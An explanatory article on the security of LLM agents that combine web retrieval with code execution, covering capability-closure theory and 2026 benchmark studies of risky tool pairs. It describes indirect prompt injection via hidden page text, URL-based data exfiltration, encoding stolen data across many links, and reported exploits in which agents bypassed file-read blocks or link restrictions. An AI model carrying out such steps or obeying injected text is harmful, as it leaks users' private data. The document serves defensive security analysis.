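# Web retrieval plus code execution in LLM agents: sandboxing and the separate safety analysis of tool combinations

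## What web retrieval and code execution each let an agent do

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop: it chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it can answer. Developers often give agents two abilities. Web retrieval means searching the web and adding pages or files to the agent's context, so the model can use facts newer than its training data. Code execution means running programs that the model has written or obtained, so it can do exact arithmetic, analyze data and convert files. Each ability has its own risks and safeguards, but the combination needs a separate analysis because text from an untrusted web page can determine what a program does, a risk that checking either tool alone will miss.

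### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins*, its March 2023 post announcing tools for the chatbot, that this text may contain useful instructions but another process has to carry them out. That process is the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which programs run. The harness passes messages back and forth but does not isolate anything by itself, so any limits have to come from checks or barriers that someone adds.

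A company might build its sales analysts a research assistant with five capabilities: web search, web fetch, Python execution, read access to a customer table the analyst has uploaded, and e-mail. A typical request would be to find which customers in the table sell to a country that has just changed its import rules, and to e-mail a summary to a colleague.

A capability is something the agent can do through a tool. A capability combination is two or more capabilities available to the same agent in one session. When the analyst's request arrives, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the request into one long text. The model reads this text and writes a tool call, a short passage in an agreed format that names the search tool and a query. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and appends the results. The model reads the longer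 text and writes its next call, perhaps to fetch one of the results. Later calls run a Python program that matches countries against the table and, finally, send the mail. The text a model can read at one time is its context window, and the calls and results from every step pass through it.

Some of the software that runs these tools may sit on the model provider's computers. Anthropic offers web search and web fetch this way through the API for its Claude models. The developer sees the call and the result without handling the execution. This saves work, but it also means the developer's own software can't inspect a page before the model reads it.

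### Why a page can give orders

The model receives its context window as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Markers show where the user's message and a tool result start, and developers train models to give these markers weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the weight is a learned tendency that no software enforces. Language models lack the separate channels that databases offer. A programmer can send a database a query through one channel and the values to fill in through another, and the database will not run a value as a command.

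A developer also can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction outside the user's message. An analyst might ask the assistant to follow the installation steps on a software project's page, which requires doing what a stranger wrote. To distinguish that page from a hostile one, the model has to infer what the user wanted from a context in which the user's own words may take up very little room. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. An analyst's request might be fifty tokens long.

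Security engineers use "untrusted content" to mean any text, image, file or tool result that someone other than the user or developer could have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model, but leaves the text where an agent might collect it.

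Suppose the assistant summarises a page about growing tomatoes, and the gardener who runs the site has added a line in white text on a white background that asks any AI system to finish with a rhyme about turnips. Human visitors can't see the line, but the fetch tool returns the text without its colours, so the model receives it like any other line and ends the summary with the rhyme. The result is harmless, but the gardener has chosen part of the assistant's output without having an account with it or any right to instruct it. If the line had asked for a tool call instead, the damage would have depended on which tools the assistant had.

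### Manipulation and mistakes

An agent can cause harm because someone manipulates it, or because it makes a mistake or goes beyond its task without anyone prompting it. OpenAI identified both dangers in 2023. Its red teamers, who attack a system on its maker's behalf, found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. In the same post, OpenAI warned of "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model in new domains", where "misaligned" means at odds with what people wanted from the model.

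The research assistant might also make mistakes without an attacker being involved. For example, the analyst might ask it to mail a colleague a short summary, and it might attach the whole customer table because the colleague could find it useful. Or a program meant to remove duplicate rows might merge two firms with similar names, causing the summary to report the wrong one.

The two sources call for partly different defences. A filter that searches web pages for hidden instructions does nothing about a faulty program. A more careful model will make fewer mistakes, but an attacker can keep rewording a page until some version works. Limits outside the model help with both. If the mail tool can send only to the company's own addresses, neither a hostile page nor a mistake by the assistant can cause it to send the table to a stranger. This kind of limit is called an allowlist, a list of permitted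 destinations or actions with everything else refused. An agent's blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. In this example, it still includes mailing the table to the wrong colleague.

### Retrieval alone

An agent that can only search and fetch web pages may read something false or follow an injected instruction to slant its answer. Less obviously, it can also send data out, because requesting a page means transmitting an address, and the address can contain data. If the model requests a page on an attacker's site and the address ends in a customer's name, the site's owner now has that name. Any route by which data or requests can leave the agent or its execution environment is a form of egress, and sending private data to someone not entitled to it is exfiltration.

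When Anthropic released its web fetch tool in September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison concluded in *Claude API* that malicious instructions that get into the context might make the model send private data to an attacker's address. Anthropic restricts which addresses the tool will fetch for this reason. Even so, the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation warned that some risk remained and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive. That advice nearly rules out the tool for the research assistant, which holds a customer table and reads the open web.

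Web requests can also change things. An agent whose browser can submit forms can place an order, post a comment or close an account, either by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. It can also unintentionally burden a site by requesting pages too quickly.

OpenAI's browsing plugin of March 2023 addressed several of these dangers by limiting what the browser could do. It handled only text and could send only GET requests, which web standards reserve for reading. This excluded what OpenAI called "transactional" operations, such as submitting a form. OpenAI rightly claimed only to reduce certain classes of risk, since a GET request can still send data out in its URL. The browser ran in a service isolated from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure. It searched through Microsoft's Bing, so it benefited from Microsoft's work on source reliability and on filtering out problematic pages. The plugin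 also respected site owners' requests to keep automated software out, limited its rate of requests, and showed users which sites it had visited. These precautions were sensible for a reading tool, but none of them separated instructions from data in the retrieved pages.

### Code execution alone

A code execution tool can give an agent many capabilities at once. Unlike a search tool, which accepts only a query, a Python interpreter accepts any program, and that program can do whatever its environment permits: read and delete files, start other processes, fill the memory, open network connections, or pick up a password left on the machine. Many failures need no attacker. An infinite loop can exhaust a server, and a careless line of code can overwrite the only copy of a file. Prompt injection is possible even without web access, because the user may upload a spreadsheet in which someone else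 has written an instruction.

The usual remedy is a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes, networks and resources a program can reach. Some sandboxes are stricter than others. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter ran Python in a firewalled sandbox, with temporary disk space and a cap on resources in each session. A session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, and users could upload files and download results. Network controls blocked the code from accessing the internet, so a program could not download a dataset, for instance, and the user had to supply it. OpenAI said its main concern was that AI-generated code could have unintended side effects in the real world, which covers errors as well as attacks. It accepted that blocking internet access made the sandbox less useful and called this "the right initial tradeoff".

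In OpenAI's 2023 design, the browser gave the model access to the web but did not run programs for it. The interpreter ran programs without web access. OpenAI discussed the safety of each tool under a separate heading.

ChatGPT kept much of that restriction. In January 2026, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reported experiments on the product's sandbox in which ordinary outbound requests from Python and other user code still failed entirely. However, package managers, the programs that install software libraries, could download them through OpenAI's curated proxies, and a special download function could fetch files from selected public addresses. These supervised routes give the sandbox some internet access, which the 2023 interpreter lacked, and each brings in material that a stranger may have written.

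### Retrieval that brings its own code

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic released versions of its search and fetch tools with "dynamic filtering". An agent with a basic search tool runs a query, loads the results into its context, fetches whole pages from several sites and reasons over all of it, though most of it may be irrelevant. With dynamic filtering, the model writes a program to process the search results or fetched pages, and only what the program keeps enters the context window.

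Developers who forgo dynamic filtering for safety reasons give up considerable performance, by Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests of two models with and without the feature on two sets of hard research questions. On BrowseComp, which asks for a single well-hidden fact, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.3% to 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On DeepsearchQA, where the agent must find every one of many correct answers, Sonnet 4.6 raised its combined score for correctness and completeness by 6.8 points, to 59.4%, and Opus 4.6 gained 7.5 points, reaching 77.3%. Across both tests the models used 24% fewer input tokens, but the token cost for Opus 4.6 rose because writing programs also uses tokens.

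The effect of filtering on prompt injection is harder to judge. A filtering program may discard a hidden instruction before the model reads it. But the model often writes its next program after reading the last one's output, so text written by strangers can influence the code it runs during ordinary searches. Anthropic's launch figures cover only accuracy and tokens. The programs run in a sandboxed container, which limits what a harmful one can reach.

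For anyone assessing an agent, the defaults matter as much as the design. The web fetch tool exists in four versions, and the date in a version's name is part of what the developer types to select it:

| Version | What it introduced | Runs code on fetched pages |
|---|---|---|
| `web_fetch_20250910` | Basic fetching | No |
| `web_fetch_20260209` | Dynamic filtering | Yes, by default |
| `web_fetch_20260309` | An option to bypass stored copies of pages | Yes, by default |
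| `web_fetch_20260318` | An option to omit used pages from the API's response | Yes, by default |

The last of these reached the API on 11 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. It was still the newest in November 2026, when the Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, listed dynamic filtering as available for Claude 4.6 and all later models. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service with a ready-made harness, web fetch is on unless the developer turns it off. Since 20 October 2026, an administrator has also been able to disable it for a whole organisation.

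Earlier in 2026, developers had to enable the code execution tool to use dynamic filtering, according to Anthropic's documentation. By August, the documentation stated that the API enables code execution automatically, so developers need not add it to the list of tools in the request. *Anthropic server tools*, a guide for users of the Symfony web framework, describes the same arrangement for web search. From the February version onward, the model calls search from within code by default. Developers can restore plain retrieval by setting the `allowed_callers` parameter to `direct` or by choosing the 2025 version of the fetch tool.

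Running retrieval from inside a program also changes how some other settings behave. A developer can cap the number of fetches in one conversation turn, which may span several API requests. According to Anthropic, fetches from earlier requests count towards the cap, except those the model made from code through dynamic filtering. The API's response includes fetched pages by default. The option added in June lets a developer omit any page that a finished program has already used. This is convenient for long tasks, but someone who later needs to know what a suspicious page contained will not find it in those responses.

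Anthropic's *Tool reference* says that the company issues a new version of a tool when its behaviour, input format or model support changes, and that older versions stay available. Changing the version date in one line of configuration can therefore add a capability. If the developers of the research assistant removed its Python tool but kept the current version of web fetch with default settings, the assistant would still write and run code.

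## Why tools that are safe apart can be unsafe together

Reviewers who test the fetch tool and the interpreter separately see pages come back as text and programs run within their limits. They don't see text from a page become a program that runs, because that takes both tools. This is true whether the developers chose the code tool or a default setting added it with web search.

### What passes between the two tools

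An agent with both tools can run code it finds on the web. Suppose the analyst asks which customers sell to the country with the new import rules, and the research assistant finds a trade blog with a short Python script for decoding tariff numbers. The model copies the script into its own program and runs it. A stranger has now written part of a program that runs in the same environment as the company's customer table. This can happen without a hidden instruction on the page, since a human analyst in a hurry might copy the script too. If the page does contain a hidden instruction, its author can also get the model to write code that appears nowhere on the page.

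Web content can also become a program's input, which is easier to overlook. The assistant may write a correct script that reads tariff numbers from a downloaded file. If the script names its output files after the values in a column, the file's author chooses where the script writes. If it passes a cell to a function that evaluates text as code, the author chooses what runs. Even a script that does neither may print a cell. The printed text then enters the context window, where it looks like output from the assistant's own program and the model may take it for an instruction.

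In the other direction, a program's output can become web requests when the program prints a list of links and the assistant fetches them. A program can pack far more data into web addresses than a model would if it wrote them itself. It can compress the customer table, encode it as letters and digits, and spread it over a hundred links, so a filter that searches outgoing addresses for customer names will find none. A rule that admits only addresses already present in the conversation will stop these requests only if it doesn't count program output as part of the conversation.

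Because the agent works in a loop, each result also shapes the next step. A program might fail because a library is missing. The model searches for the library, finds a page recommending a package with almost the same name as the library, and installs it. Each step made sense given the result before it, so someone reading the log afterwards might find nothing odd in any single step.

Files can make a web page's influence last longer. The assistant may save notes on a page and read them back an hour later, when the page has dropped out of the context window. The notes then look like the assistant's own work, although a stranger supplied the wording. The delay can help an attacker, because an instruction to steal the customer table fails if the assistant reads it only before the analyst uploads the table, but a saved copy can be read again afterwards. If the sandbox keeps its files between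 sessions, the text can remain after the conversation ends.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, describe such hand-overs between "skills", the packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. They link one skill to another whenever the output or side effects of the first change what the second receives, whether the agent calls it, or how the agent judges it. These links depend on the task. For example, a skill that lists file names is linked to a skill that sends reports only when a task leads the agent to treat the list as the things to be reported. A diagram of the software's interfaces will miss some of these links because the model creates them as it reads.

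### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formally explains why separate checks fail. He represents capabilities as points in a directed hypergraph, a structure in which each rule links a set of preconditions to a set of effects and fires only when all its preconditions are present. An arrow in an ordinary graph links one point to one other point, so it can represent that one capability is enough to gain another, but not that two are needed together. Once an agent gains a capability in this model, it keeps it.

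The closure of a set of capabilities is everything an agent can reach by repeatedly combining what it has. The computation starts with the agent's own capabilities. Each round adds the effects of every rule whose preconditions are all in the current set. When a round adds nothing new, the set has reached a fixed point, which is the closure. The process must end because the list of possible capabilities is finite and every earlier round adds at least one.

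To compute the closure, Spera gives each rule a counter of the preconditions it still lacks, lowers the counter as each one becomes available, and fires the rule when it reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. The agent's developer also has to name the forbidden outcomes. A set of capabilities counts as safe if its closure contains none of them.

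The smallest case in which separate checks fail involves two tools, web retrieval and code execution, and one forbidden outcome, running a stranger's program. Neither tool leads to that outcome alone, but the two together do.

- Starting from r alone, the rule lacks x and can't fire. The closure is {r}, which is safe.
- Starting from x alone, the rule lacks r. The closure is {x}, which is also safe.
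- Starting from both, the rule fires in the first round. The closure is {r, x, f}, which is unsafe.

Spera gives the same example with abstract labels and says that it requires exactly three capabilities. One of the three is the forbidden outcome, so two tools are enough to produce it.

The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any forbidden outcome would trace back through the rules to a single starting capability, and checking that capability alone would have found the problem. Separate checks are therefore enough for harms that need only one tool, such as a runaway program exhausting a server.

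The closure includes every consequence of the rules the user wrote down, but it misses any that depend on a rule they left out. In the example, code execution by itself comes out as safe because no rule covers uploaded spreadsheets, which can also carry a stranger's instruction.

### Harms that need three capabilities

An obvious response is to test every pair of tools, but some harms need three capabilities. Suppose the research assistant's fetch tool refuses any address that the model has composed itself, while programs in the sandbox can contact the internet. The developers are willing to let a stranger's program run inside the sandbox, and they forbid only one outcome, which is customer data reaching a stranger. Leaving aside e-mail and any text hidden in the table itself, the closure grows like this:

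| Round | What the agent can now reach | What made it reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Web fetch, Python, the customer table | The agent starts with these |
| 1 | A stranger's instructions in the context window | Web fetch |
| 2 | A program that does what the stranger wants | The instructions and Python |
| 3 | Customer data on the stranger's server | The program and the customer table |
| 4 | Nothing new | No further rule fires |

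No two of these three capabilities are enough to leak the table. With web fetch and Python, the stranger's program runs but finds no customer data. With web fetch and the table, the agent receives the stranger's instructions, but the fetch tool refuses the address that would carry the data out. With Python and the table, the agent never receives the instructions. A reviewer who tested each pair would approve all of them, yet an agent with all three capabilities would leak the table. The leak requires all three, even though no rule in this example has more than two preconditions, because the rules form a chain.

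A single rule can also have three preconditions. In Spera's travel-booking example, an agent needs all three of the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search to find the best price, and any two of them yield nothing. That outcome is harmless, but a forbidden one could also require three capabilities together.

Spera calls a set of capabilities minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one member is removed. Web fetch, Python and the customer table form such a set in the example. In this model, adding capabilities can never make an unsafe set safe. A filter or a network block can make an agent safer, but it counts as deleting a rule, not adding a capability. A developer who adds a tool to an approved agent can't show that the agent is still safe just by testing the new tool with each old one, because the harm may require the new tool and two old ones together.

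### What the theorem does and doesn't establish

The theorem proves that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, so an agent isn't necessarily safe just because each of its tools is. It doesn't establish how often this happens, which tools it happens to, or how bad the result is.

Spera claims little mathematical novelty for the theorem. He calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that logicians already knew the underlying fact and that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. He claims to have put the fact in a form usable for AI agents. His companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), restates the theorem in Datalog, a simple logic language for databases, where the whole counterexample is the rule "p₁ and p₂ imply q". He adds that any system with such joint rules will show the same failure. This is slightly too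 strong, because a joint rule that leads only to harmless outcomes causes no safety failure.

Computer security has a similar, older result about information. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) cites McCullough, who showed in 1988 that two systems can each have non-interference but lose it when the outputs of one become the inputs of the other. Non-interference means that nothing a system's secret users do affects what its public users can see. An agent that reads the web and runs code raises both McCullough's concern about information leaks and Spera's concern about what an agent becomes able to do, since a program's output can become a web request that a stranger receives.

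Spera examined 900 recorded or annotated sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench G3 and TaskBench, and found at least one joint precondition in 383 of them, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. In these tasks, some step needed two or more earlier results at once, as a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel. Spera points out that the results don't show that any safety incident occurred.

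The 42.6% figure is also best treated as approximate. An automated rule identified the joint preconditions in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand, and for ToolBench they agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. But Spera accepts that the automated rule may have systematically overcounted or undercounted, and one team processed both datasets. Results from two further benchmarks he lists are still pending. The figure's origin is also unclear, because Spera's companion paper attributes it to sessions in a telecommunications deployment with twelve capabilities. Despite these doubts, tasks for agents with many tools often involve joint preconditions, so developers have reason to expect this dangerous kind of rule.

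### How often safe skills form a risky pair

Three studies from 2026 have tried to measure how often safe parts become unsafe when combined, and all three looked at skills. A skill can contain almost anything, from a calendar helper to a script that runs shell commands, so the results describe skills in general. None of the studies measures the combination of web retrieval and code execution separately, so their rates can't be applied directly to an agent such as the research assistant.

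Wang and colleagues built a measurement system called SkillReact and applied it to 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A scanner searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, writing files, contacting the network and starting programs. The team also defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. One of them, data exfiltration, combines reading files with sending data over the network.

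The scanner first checked skills one at a time and flagged 869 that each had all the capabilities in at least one of ten forbidden patterns. The remaining 651 matched none of the patterns, though they could still have bugs or be malicious. Wang and colleagues then formed all 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, pooled the capabilities of each pair, and checked the patterns again. They flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Data exfiltration appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, since skills that read files and skills that use the network are both common.

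The 22.25% is an upper limit on what this scanner could find, as the team says. The scanner reacts to words as well as code, so it can count a line saying that a skill needs no API keys as evidence that the skill handles them. To find out how many hits (one pair matching one pattern) were real, the researchers sampled 200, 20 for each pattern. Two language models from different companies judged each hit, and a human who could see both verdicts then reviewed all 200.

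After weighting the patterns by how often they occurred, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the hits were real risks rather than false alarms, with a confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The auditor upheld 9 of 20 hits for privilege escalation (gaining more power over a machine than one should have), but only 2 of 20 for data exfiltration, the most common pattern.

Estimating the number of risky pairs from the number of hits requires another assumption, because one pair can match several patterns. If a pair's hits are either all real or all false, about 4.05% of the 211,575 pairs are risky. Wang and colleagues calculate that the share can't exceed 6.78% if their estimate for the hits is right. A user who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, and at 4.05% about two of them would be risky. A scanner that examines one skill at a time can't find these pairs,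 because every skill in the pool has passed.

The audit is the study's weak point because one person made all the final judgements after seeing the two models' verdicts, and the team did not measure how often a second person would agree. The human never overruled the models when they agreed, which could mean that the models were right or that the human deferred to them. The study also assumes that all installed skills share one session without barriers between them, and it covers only pairs, so it misses every harm that needs three skills.

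One of the ten patterns comes close to web retrieval with code execution. Wang and colleagues call it the dropper, after malware that fetches and installs other malware. It combines network access, writing files and starting programs, which are enough to download, save and run a program. The scanner flagged 797 pairs of skills for this pattern, and the auditor upheld 2 of the 20 that the team sampled. Twenty cases are too few to estimate this pattern's rate reliably, but they do confirm that two skills can together provide the download-and-run combination when each lacks part of it.

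### What agents do when the combination is available

A developer can count pairs to learn what an agent could do with its skills. Xie and colleagues used a benchmark called SCR-Bench to test what agents actually did in an environment of mock files, services and schedules. They counted a trial as harmful only if the environment changed in a harmful way, so merely describing a dangerous action did not count.

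The part on "capability flow" is the closest to the flows between web and code. Each of its 150 cases has one skill that can find something, such as a device or a file, and another that can act on it. Nine models attempted each case five times under every condition. With the finding skill alone, no model caused harm. With the acting skill alone, models caused harm in 1.4% of trials on average. With both skills and a neutrally worded task, the average rose to 33.6%. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target it had found.

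The near-zero results in isolation follow from the design, because an agent that can only find things has no means of doing the harm. The comparison confirms that these harms need both skills, much as the closure calculation would predict. Agents connected the skills in a third of trials without being told to form a harmful chain, which is the more informative result. When Xie and colleagues spelled out the chain in the task, the average rose only to 35.9%. This suggests that the models that would complete the chain mostly did so without explicit instructions.

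In the tests of trust transfer, agents were asked to install a harmful skill, either by itself or after another skill had reviewed it favourably. Across five models with 401 trials each, the average installation rate was 1.10% without a review and 83.89% with one. (The paper's introduction wrongly describes this second average as a minimum, but its tables are clear.) With a review, four of the five models were at 96.5% or higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 25.19%. An agent with web access can face the same situation without a reviewing skill, because a web page that praises a software package may serve as the endorsement.

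Xie and colleagues also tested whether agents mistake advice for permission. Across ten models and 118 decisions, models approved risky requests 15.7% of the time after unrelated context, 27.0% after ordinary context about the task, and 34.0% after strongly worded advice from another skill. This is weaker evidence about combinations, because ordinary context raised the approval rate to 27.0% without any advice from another skill. In a subset of 52 decisions, models approved risky requests less often after plain findings from another skill (18.4%) than after ordinary context (35.1%).

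The third study, *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), starts from eight kinds of attack, including stealing credentials and secretly running commands. For each attack, its system, CRIME, searched 4,000 public skills for 70 pairs whose combined functions covered what the attack required. In one pair, the first skill loads settings and secret keys from a local file, and the second sends whatever data it receives to a web address. Each skill has a legitimate use, but an agent that uses them in sequence can send the keys to an outsider. About 98% of the selected skills passed each of three security scanners.

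Zhou and colleagues ran the pairs unmodified and counted an attack as successful only when the harmful effect appeared in the sandbox. With prompts that helped the agent connect the two skills, the attacks succeeded in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. One such prompt asks the agent to review a settings file and then run a connection test against an outside address. Theft of SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, raised the GPT-4o-mini average by succeeding in 42.9% of trials. No other attack exceeded 8.6% with that model.

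The researchers searched for pairs that could cause harm, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary pairs do. They do show that an attacker need not write any malicious software. Someone who knows the goal can choose a pair of existing tools from a public registry that sometimes achieves it.

### The objection from the model's disposition

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the combination matters much, because an agent with dangerous tools does no harm unless its model uses them dangerously. On this view, a safety analysis should focus on the model's tendency to carry out or refuse harmful steps, and the list of tools is secondary.

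The best support comes from SkillReact, in which Wang and colleagues asked models outright to download a program and run it, varying only the skills described in the system prompt. Each condition had 18 trials, three for each of six models from companies other than Anthropic. The pair of skills that formed the dropper pattern did not raise compliance. The models complied in 11 trials with that pair, 12 with an unrelated pair, 11 or 12 with a single skill, and 17 with no skills.

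Models differed greatly. In a separate test with the same request, three Claude models were each given real tools and nine trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program every time. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded it in eight trials but never ran it, and refused once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, and the model determines whether the agent uses it.

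The control supports the second half of that conclusion better than it supports the sceptic. The request was explicit, so the models didn't have to discover a harmful chain or be led into one by a stranger's text. The six models also had no tools to run. The researchers graded the models' written replies, and a model can write "I'll download and run it" whether or not it is able to, so the control can't show what working tools make possible. It also didn't include Haiku, the Claude model that complied every time.

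Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether the pair matters. They gave agents strictly benign prompts, such as a request to review a settings file and list what was missing, and varied how they chose the pairs of skills. Pairs with complementary functions led to the harmful outcome in 17.0% of trials, compared with 7.1% for pairs that only shared a subject with the attack and 3.1% for random pairs. The choice of skills therefore makes a large difference when nobody asks for harm. The 17.0% seems high for such innocent requests, and another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact number. The gap between complementary and random pairs would be expected if most random pairs lack a function that the attack needs.

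A model's disposition matters a great deal. In the capability-flow tests of Xie and colleagues, models with the same skills and tasks ranged from 0.0% harmful outcomes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. But disposition is a poor thing to depend on, because it can change between versions. GPT-5.4 caused harm in 4.4% of trials and its successor GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, so a developer could have lost most of the protection through a routine upgrade. A model that resists one kind of combination may also not resist another. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful chain in the neutral capability-flow tests, but it installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials after a favourable review.

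In an early part of the SkillReact study, Wang and colleagues tried to use prompt injection to lead three Claude models into harmful tool calls, and failed in all 27 trials. That is encouraging, but with so few trials, the attack's true success rate could still be around one in ten. An attacker can also keep trying new wordings on a page that thousands of agents read.

### Whether combining tools multiplies risk

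People sometimes say that combining tools multiplies risk. Xie and colleagues provide a way to make this precise. For any path from one skill to another in a given task, they define risk as a product:

risk = probability that the agent takes the path × probability of harm once it has taken it

If an agent has a 20% chance of running code from a web page, and such code causes harm half the time, the chance of harm from running web code is 10%. If either probability is zero, that chance is also zero.

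This product settles part of the dispute over disposition. If the agent lacks a tool that the path requires, the risk from that path is zero, whatever the model is inclined to do. Adding the tool makes a positive risk possible. The combination therefore creates a risk that neither tool had, rather than multiplying an existing one, and the model's disposition influences how large the new risk is. The benchmark's harm rates measure only the product, so they don't show which factor differs between models. A low rate may mean that a model seldom connected the skills, or that it connected them and stopped before the harmful step.

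"Multiplies" is easier to defend when it refers to the number of paths. An agent with n skills can have as many as nᵏ sequences of k steps, so each new skill can add many paths. For N paths with the same average risk r, Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one leads to harm as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. With a risk of 1% per path, ten paths give about 9.6% and a hundred give about 63%. As long as the total is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of paths.

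The formula treats the paths as independent, though real paths are likely to depend on each other. It is presented as a way of accounting for risk, not as a claim about real failures. A model that refuses to run one downloaded program will probably refuse the next one too, and if the paths all succeed or fail together, a hundred are no more dangerous than one. Most of the possible sequences are also harmless. The research assistant's developers therefore can't use the formula to calculate their agent's risk, but they can use it to see what their options would achieve. A more cautious model lowers the chance that the agent follows a path. Taking away the customer table removes every path that ends with the table leaking, whichever model they install later.

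## Listing the agent's capabilities and analysing each combination

The developers could make the research assistant safer by removing the customer table or, for example, by cutting off the sandbox's network. To compare such options, they need to know everything the assistant can do and what each combination of capabilities makes possible. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies that deploy agents, *Agent security in the enterprise*, recommends starting with the components: the credentials, the environment in which the agent runs, the gateways that approve or refuse its requests, and the tools. It also tells companies to review each capability alone and in combination with others.

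OpenAI gives two examples of risks that a review of tool combinations can find. An agent that can access sensitive data and send messages outside the organization could disclose that data. A shell, which runs typed commands, can bypass higher-level controls if its network access is unrestricted. OpenAI discussed its browser and code interpreter separately in 2023, but it now wants tests of combinations to be "first-class security tests".

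It is sensible to review each component separately first, because the analysis of combinations depends on facts these reviews establish, such as whether the sandbox can contact the internet. But a team may run out of time and treat the separate reviews as the whole analysis.

### Finding every capability

The assistant's configuration names five tools, but this list leaves out capabilities that people don't usually think of as tools. Willison's (2026) *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects more than a year of reported security failures in commercial agents, several of which depended on an easily overlooked capability.

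Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that any web request can carry stolen data, including a request for an image or a click on a link that the agent has shown its user. In May 2026 he described a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could e-mail its own user without approval, and its messages could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened a message, the mail program requested the image, and that request could carry private data to the attacker. An allowlist that restricts the research assistant to company addresses would not prevent this, so the inventory entry for e-mail has to cover what the recipient's mail program loads.

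Search tools can have a similar gap. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that the agent in Notion, a note-taking product, had a search tool that accepted web addresses as well as queries. His attack used a PDF containing instructions in hidden white text for the agent to combine client names and revenue figures into a web address and "search" for it.

Enabling one feature may also enable another. Willison found in 2025 that turning on web search in the consumer Claude app also gave the model a fetch tool, much as the newer versions of Anthropic's API tools also enable code execution. Package installation combines several capabilities in one command. Willison gives the hypothetical example of a project page with instructions for an agent to fetch some model files before running the project's tests. The suggested command downloads and runs a malicious package, which sends out every file it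 can read.

Some connectors give an agent several capabilities at once. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that anyone can file, open the user's private repositories and publish changes publicly. An inventory that lists "GitHub" as one capability would not show that these actions together could let an attacker steal private data. The entries should therefore name actions, such as reading public issues or creating a pull request.

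A restriction on one tool may be ineffective if another tool can do the same thing. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this in November 2025 with Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to a file of secret keys, so the Gemini model read the file with a shell command instead. If the research assistant's Python tool can start a shell, the developers need to list everything the shell can reach.

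Updates can change entries too. OpenAI warns that a connector with read-only access today may gain a write action or a new destination later. It recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the capability's owner has reviewed them. Each entry needs an owner, a source, an expected effect, the deployments that may use it and the version, since a version change can add a capability. The developers can then run a few ordinary tasks and compare the list with a log of the programs that started and the addresses the assistant contacted. This can reveal a missing entry, but it can't prove that the list is complete.

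### Labelling what each capability does

The developers then answer four questions about each capability. Does it admit untrusted content? Does it read private data? Does it change state, meaning that something is different afterwards, such as a file or an order? Does it send data out? These are reasonable answers for the research assistant:

| Capability | Admits untrusted content | Reads private data | Changes state | Sends data out |
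|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | No | No | No, if it accepts only queries |
| Web fetch | Yes | No | No, if it can only read pages | Yes |
| Python, no network | No | No, if the sandbox holds no secrets | Only files in the sandbox | No |
| Python, open network | Yes | No, if the sandbox holds no secrets | Yes, including on outside servers | Yes |
| Customer table | No, if staff wrote all of it | Yes | No | No |
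| E-mail, sending only | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Several answers depend on a judgement. Every search query reaches the company that runs the search engine, so answering "no" to whether web search can send data out assumes that company is an acceptable recipient. Web fetch gets a "yes" even if it refuses addresses that the model has composed. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around such a restriction in the Claude app. The fetch tool would follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and told the model to spell out its user's name by moving from page to page. The requests to his site revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, but the restriction has already failed once, so it doesn't justify changing the answer to "no".

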